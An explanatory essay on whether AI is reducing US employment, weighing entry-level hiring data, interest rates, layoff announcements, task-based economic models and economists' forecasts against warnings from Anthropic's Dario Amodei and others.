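Entry-level jobs seem to have suffered most where AI is common. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements for entry-level positions was 3% to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but almost unchanged across the whole economy. This modest drop is consistent with a smaller effect than the Stanford figures suggest.

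The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs depends heavily on the trend line. If annual growth were a quarter of a percentage point below its pre-pandemic rate, projected office employment would be about 1.7% lower after seven years, and the estimate would fall by nearly 600,000. Slower growth is quite plausible in a country with an ageing population and little immigration.

The choice of industries also affects the estimate. Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, got a figure twice as large in *Three Million Missing Jobs* by looking at finance, information, and professional and business services. About 2 million of those missing jobs were in professional and business services.

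RAISE US also has an interest in the subject. It has more than $500 million to spend on retraining workers for an economy with AI, and *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among RAISE US's partners. These ties and its retraining budget are a reason to check its estimate, but the companies have reasons to play down job losses as well as to advertise how powerful their products are. The researchers say that AI may not fully explain the gap.

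### Interest rates, over-hiring and older trends

The main alternative explanation to AI is higher interest rates. The US central bank raised rates from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% by mid-2023. Technology companies are especially sensitive to rates because investors value them for profits many years away. They also employ many people in occupations exposed to AI, so a fall in hiring caused by interest rates would look much like one caused by AI.

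The timing suggests that interest rates, rather than AI, caused the first part of the slowdown. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in the core white-collar industries peaked in November 2022 and had since fallen by 1.9%. ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month, after companies had in effect made their hiring decisions, so it can't have caused the peak. Interest rates are still holding back employment. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the latest weakness to borrowing costs and inflation without mentioning AI.

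Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a good partial answer to whether higher interest rates explain the decline in employment among young workers. They compare workers within the same company in the same month, which cancels out anything that affects the whole company equally, including a rise in interest rates. The decline remained, even when they left out technology companies. They can't fully rule out that some companies responded to expensive borrowing by cutting some junior jobs more than others. For example, a company short of money might cancel a new software project and cut its junior programmers but keep its junior receptionists.

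The second explanation is over-hiring. Many companies, especially in technology, hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, when borrowing was cheap and customers had moved online, and later had more staff than they needed.

Levanon replies that employment in the white-collar industries he studied had only just returned to its pre-pandemic trend by late 2022. If over-hiring fully explained the later decline, employment should have been well above the trend and then dropped back to it. Instead it kept falling further below the trend, and the gap was still widening in early 2026. This is a strong argument about these industries as a group, but it applies less well to technology companies, some of which nearly doubled their staff during the pandemic. It also assumes that the old trend was still the right benchmark.

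Past over-hiring becomes a less convincing explanation as time passes, because a company that hired too many people in 2021 should have corrected that by 2026.

Trends that began before ChatGPT are harder to dismiss. IBISWorld's *More Degrees, Tougher Odds* uses data from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on graduates aged 22 to 27, who for decades nearly always had lower unemployment than the workforce as a whole. Their advantage began to shrink in 2018 and had disappeared by 2021, the year before ChatGPT. Something other than chatbots was already making a degree less valuable to employers, perhaps the growing number of graduates.

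Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested for an older trend against graduates in general by applying their exposure scores to earlier years. The scores did not predict how young workers fared before language models were widely used, even when unemployment rose sharply in the pandemic. Such a trend therefore can't easily explain their result, which compares exposed jobs with others.

Researchers disagree about whether AI has affected hiring. LinkedIn (2026) concluded in January that the wider economy explained the sluggish job market better than AI did, and that AI had not yet affected entry-level roles. LinkedIn has a huge amount of hiring data, but its owner, Microsoft, sells AI to employers.

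Interest rates and the end of the hiring boom probably started the slowdown, and AI has probably since made it worse for young people in the most exposed jobs. The evidence for AI's effect comes mainly from American data that end in 2025. The size of that effect is uncertain and may be fairly small.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

News stories about job losses usually start with a company that says AI was the reason. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the layoffs that American employers announce and the reasons they give. In 2025, it found that employers had attributed 54,836 of about 1.2 million planned cuts to AI, or 4.5%.

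The country's employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. Even if all the announcements were accurate, they would account for less than 0.3% of the year's layoffs.

Company announcements that blame job cuts on AI may not be accurate, because companies choose which reasons to give. Investors may react better to hearing that AI has made a company more efficient than to hearing that its sales are poor. Amazon linked AI to its plan to cut 14,000 office jobs in October 2025. Days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least" and attributed them to the company's culture.

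Some companies cut jobs because of AI without any software taking over the work. Data centres are extremely expensive, and a company may lay people off to pay for them. This differs from what most people fear, which is that AI will do their jobs.

New York State offers a small test of such claims. In 2025 it began asking employers who file a legal notice of mass layoffs to tick a box if automation was a cause, and by that summer none had ticked it. A false statement is riskier on an official form than in a press release, but companies may also have left the box blank to avoid bad publicity.

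Employers can sincerely overestimate what AI can do. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later it was hiring people again because the quality of service had suffered. The same optimism appears in two yearly surveys of companies by the consulting firm McKinsey, cited in *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). In the first, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the next, 14% said it had, and about two-thirds reported little or no change.

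Layoff announcements can also understate AI's effect on jobs. Small firms rarely announce layoffs, and a company that leaves a post empty when someone retires has no layoff to announce. If the Burning Glass researchers are right that the missing office workers were never hired, even an accurate count of layoffs would leave out almost all of them.

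## How much unemployment do economists expect from AI?

In a detailed survey that ended in February 2026, the typical economist expected American unemployment to be 5% in 2030, or 6% if AI improves extremely fast. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has warned of 10% to 20%. The 4.0% rate in November 2026 is evidence against forecasts of heavy job losses by now, but it doesn't show which forecast is right, because most people who fear for jobs are thinking of the next decade or two. Pew, for instance, asks about the next 20 years.

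### Tasks, demand and new work

Many economists use an account of automation by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who treat a job as a bundle of tasks. When a machine takes over some tasks, employers need fewer people for them. But the machine also lowers costs, so customers buy more, and employers need more people for the tasks it can't do. Customers may also spend what they save on other things. Over time new tasks appear, such as running a website. Total employment falls only if the losses outweigh these gains.

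Suppose a town has 100 bookkeepers. Each serves 10 small firms, which pay $100 a week each, so a bookkeeper earns $1,000. AI software then takes over half of the work. A bookkeeper can now serve 20 firms, and the price per firm falls to $60, made up of $50 for the bookkeeper and $10 for the software. The number of bookkeepers the town needs depends on how many more firms want one at the lower price. Economists describe this with the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%:

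clients = 1,000 × (100 / 60)^e

| Elasticity (e) | Clients | Bookkeepers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1,291 | 65 |
| 1 | 1,667 | 83 |
| 2 | 2,778 | 139 |

The same software eliminates half the jobs in the top row and creates 39 in the bottom row. Keeping all 100 bookkeepers employed would require twice as many clients, which means a price elasticity of demand of about 1.36. Demand for bookkeeping is probably less elastic than that, since a firm needs only one set of accounts, but cheaper computer programs might attract many new buyers.

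The 35 jobs lost at an elasticity of 0.5 needn't all disappear from the economy. Firms now spend about $77,500 a week on bookkeeping, so they have $22,500 left for other things, enough to pay 22 people the old wage. Another $12,900 goes to the software company, which may spend it on computer chips. New tasks, such as advising firms on their cash flow, could make up the rest. The bookkeepers who lost their jobs may not be the people who get the new ones.

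Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated in 2019 that from 1947 to 1987, new tasks raised the demand for American workers about as fast as automation reduced it. Over the next 30 years automation sped up, and new tasks made up for only about half of its effect. Their account assumes that people are better than machines at some tasks. If AI could do the new tasks more cheaply too, it would do most of the work created by extra demand.

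### The 47% forecast

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation. Working with machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a program on those labels and on ratings of skills such as dexterity, originality and persuasion, to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. "High risk" meant a probability above 70%.

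Many people took the figure as a prediction that almost half of all jobs would vanish. Frey and Osborne claimed only that computers could do the work in these occupations after an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". They did not estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, count the new jobs that might appear or forecast unemployment. Their period doesn't end until about 2033, but the United States has about 20 million more jobs than in 2013.

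The estimate also depended on treating each occupation as a single unit. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in a study for the OECD, accounted for differences in the tasks that people in the same occupation do, and got 9%. Frey and Osborne also misjudged which occupations machines would affect first. They gave writers and most software developers about a 4% probability of automation, but these occupations are now among the most exposed to chatbots.

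### Exposure, productivity and displacement

The International Monetary Fund's best-known figure is also about exposure. In *Gen-AI* (2024), Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues estimated that AI would affect almost 40% of jobs worldwide and about 60% in rich countries. They thought that roughly half of the exposed jobs in rich countries could benefit, because AI would make workers more productive. Neither the 60% nor the half not expected to benefit is a forecast of job losses.

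Acemoglu himself made one of the most sceptical estimates, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It concerns productivity, but it implies small effects on jobs as well. He multiplied three numbers: the share of work exposed to AI (about 20%), the part of that work worth automating within ten years (about 23%) and the average saving on it (about 14%):

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.14 ≈ 0.0064

That is a gain of less than 1% over a decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Less than 5% of work would be taken over by AI or made easier by it. But the estimate of savings came from experiments with early chatbots, and the result is very sensitive to the inputs. If AI affected 50% of work, and employers automated 60% of that and cut its cost by 40%, the gain would be 12%.

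Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs assume that AI will raise productivity by 15%. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, the bank's Joseph Briggs estimated in October that AI would displace up to 9% of workers and that slower hiring would reduce employment by another 3%. In August 2025, he had estimated that AI would displace 6% to 7% of workers, using the same productivity assumption.

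Most displaced workers find another job, so the number unemployed at any time is smaller than the total displaced. Goldman's 9% displacement estimate is about 15 million workers over a decade, or 125,000 a month. That is a small addition to the usual 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals a month in the United States. If each displaced worker needed five months to find a job, about 625,000 would be unemployed at any time, which would add 0.4 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

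Briggs thinks the cuts will probably be concentrated in recessions rather than spread so evenly. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and held steady while the economy grew. If companies displaced all 15 million workers during a two-year slump, when a job search might take ten months, about 6 million people would be out of work because of AI. That would add 3.7 points to the unemployment rate, on top of the recession's own effect. If Briggs is right about the timing, the calm figures of 2026 are weak evidence of how large the effect will eventually be.

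### What economists forecast when asked for numbers

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. The researchers described three levels of AI progress by 2030, and participants estimated how likely each was and what its effects would be. The table gives the economists' average probability for each level and their median forecasts of American unemployment.

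| AI by 2030 | Example | Chance | Unemployment in 2030 | Unemployment in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Does half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 39% | 5% | 5% |
| Moderate | Does almost all freelance software jobs that take five days | 47% | 5% | 6% |
| Rapid | Outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks | 14% | 6% | 6% |

Even in the rapid scenario, the economists expected AI to raise unemployment by only about one percentage point. The AI specialists were more pessimistic about 2050, forecasting 8% unemployment in that scenario. In their written explanations, economists often noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to change productivity. They also mentioned shortages of power, chips and data centres.

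The unemployment rate leaves out most of the job losses these economists expect. In the rapid scenario, only 55% of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 59.2% in the slow one and about 62% now. Among today's 270 million American adults, the rapid scenario would mean about 12 million fewer people with jobs than the slow one, but only about 1 million more unemployed. The others would have left the labour force, as many Americans did in 2026. Karger and colleagues put the number of jobs lost to AI at around 10 million. The economists were also very unsure, with an 80% range for participation in the rapid scenario of 45.5% to 61%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

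AI has since progressed faster in software than the economists expected. By November 2026, METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete with 50% reliability, had reached about 40 hours. The moderate scenario had AI completing freelance jobs of that length four years later. However, Karger and colleagues counted an ability only if AI was as reliable and cheap as a person, and their scenarios also required household robots. Another panel, which answered in February 2026, thought rapid progress more likely than this one did, but its economic forecasts were almost the same.

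Forecasts for the coming year are even more modest. In mid-2026 the Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search website, surveyed a panel of more than 100 economists and labour-market analysts. The survey found that 52% expected AI to reduce employment at least slightly over the next year, 35% expected a net gain and 13% expected no effect. The panel forecast that unemployment would rise from 4.2% to about 4.4% by the end of 2026, but it has instead fallen to 4.0%.

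### Amodei's warning

In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, which means by May 2030 at the latest. With today's labour force, 10% unemployment would mean about 10 million more unemployed Americans than now, and 20% about 27 million more.

The two parts of the warning are hard to reconcile. The Burning Glass researchers counted about 32 million American white-collar jobs. If a third of them are entry-level, losing half of those would put about 5 million people out of work and raise the unemployment rate by about 3 points, even if none of those people found another job. For unemployment to reach 10%, job losses would have to spread far beyond entry-level work, or laid-off workers would have to cut their spending enough to cause a recession.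 The estimated rise would be larger under a broader definition of white-collar work.

Amodei's emphasis has since shifted, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was a "general labor substitute for humans" and could create a lasting underclass. In May he invoked the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. If AI does 90% of a job, Amodei argued, people will do the remaining 10% and become ten times as productive. As in the bookkeeping example, everyone keeps their job only if demand grows as much as productivity, here tenfold. Fortune reports that he left the choice to companies, which could do the same work with fewer resources or more work with the same resources.

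By June he was gloomier again. In an essay quoted by Business Today (2026), he argued that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", though he wanted governments and companies to do everything possible to prevent it. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026), published that month, is more cautious, and the company admits it can't say how much displacement to expect. The company also proposed a tax on itself to cushion the losses.

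In September Anthropic described three levels of disruption to American jobs. The headline figure in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) is the loss of a fifth of white-collar jobs within four years. By Burning Glass's count that is about 6.4 million jobs, which would raise unemployment to nearly 8% if nobody found other work. That is as high as in a severe recession but below Amodei's original range.

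Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. One reason was that no occupation in the government's database has all its tasks done by Claude. Another was that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks Claude automates. However, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations. McCrory's forecast covers one year and Amodei's covers five, so both could be right.

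### The case for rapid change

Economists have become more worried in 2026. In April, The Star's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026) reported that economists, who had tended to blame interest rates for graduates' troubles, were changing their tone. In July, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement calling for urgent preparation, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Newsday reports that they wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did. The Los Angeles Times' *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring ‘Large-Scale Job Displacement’* (2026) highlighted the risk to jobs.

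The signatories warned of what could happen and urged governments to prepare, which is reasonable even if the chance is modest. So Acemoglu could sign without abandoning his 2024 estimate of what existing AI would probably do. Some signatories work for AI companies, and Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, was at Anthropic on leave from the University of Virginia.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster change. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the forecasters thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

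These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, not how widely it will be adopted. But if the forecasters are right, something like the economists' rapid scenario could arrive two or three years early, and there are few historical precedents for what would follow. The forecasters' estimate of AI's effect on research is hard for outsiders to check, and it may not apply to fields where experiments take months or need equipment.

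### What the disagreement turns on

Tom Cunningham, another organiser of the July statement, has argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the spread in economists' forecasts into its sources. For unemployment in 2030, 81% of the spread came from each economist's own uncertainty about what would happen in a given scenario, and 15% came from disagreement between economists about what would happen in that scenario. Disagreement about which scenario was likely accounted for only 0.2%.

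Cunningham may still be right about the wider debate. The economists in the survey had fairly similar views of AI, so differences over its progress couldn't explain much of their disagreement. But they differ from the AI Futures Project largely over how fast AI will progress, since a typical economist gave rapid progress by 2030 about a one in ten chance. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their survey may have missed the most extreme views in the industry.

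Even if people agree on what AI will be able to do, its effect on unemployment depends heavily on how quickly it is adopted. Displacing 15 million workers in two years would be a crisis, but doing so over 30 years would barely disturb the labour market. Economists who expect adoption to take decades point to earlier technologies, which required new factories and power lines. Korinek replies that AI may leave societies only a few years to adapt. Chatbots do spread faster than electricity did, because anyone with an internet connection can use one. But reorganising a hospital or a bank around them takes longer, and in late 2026 only about a quarter of American companies use AI.

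The hardest part to forecast is whether new work will appear. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, is reasonably confident that AI won't cause long-lasting mass unemployment, though he expects painful changes in what people do and earn. He objects that people who predict both explosive growth and mass unemployment rarely explain who will buy all the extra output. If there are buyers, some of them will probably want things that people make or do. The objection is weaker if most of the income goes to a few owners of AI, who could spend it on more data centres.

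New work could also be badly paid. In an economy modelled by Korinek, AI can do nearly everything and productivity grows by more than 18% a year, but wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. In Indeed's survey, 57% of the panel expected AI to push down graduates' pay over the next year, while 34% expected it to push down pay for workers without a degree. Pay could therefore fall a long way before the unemployment rate rose.
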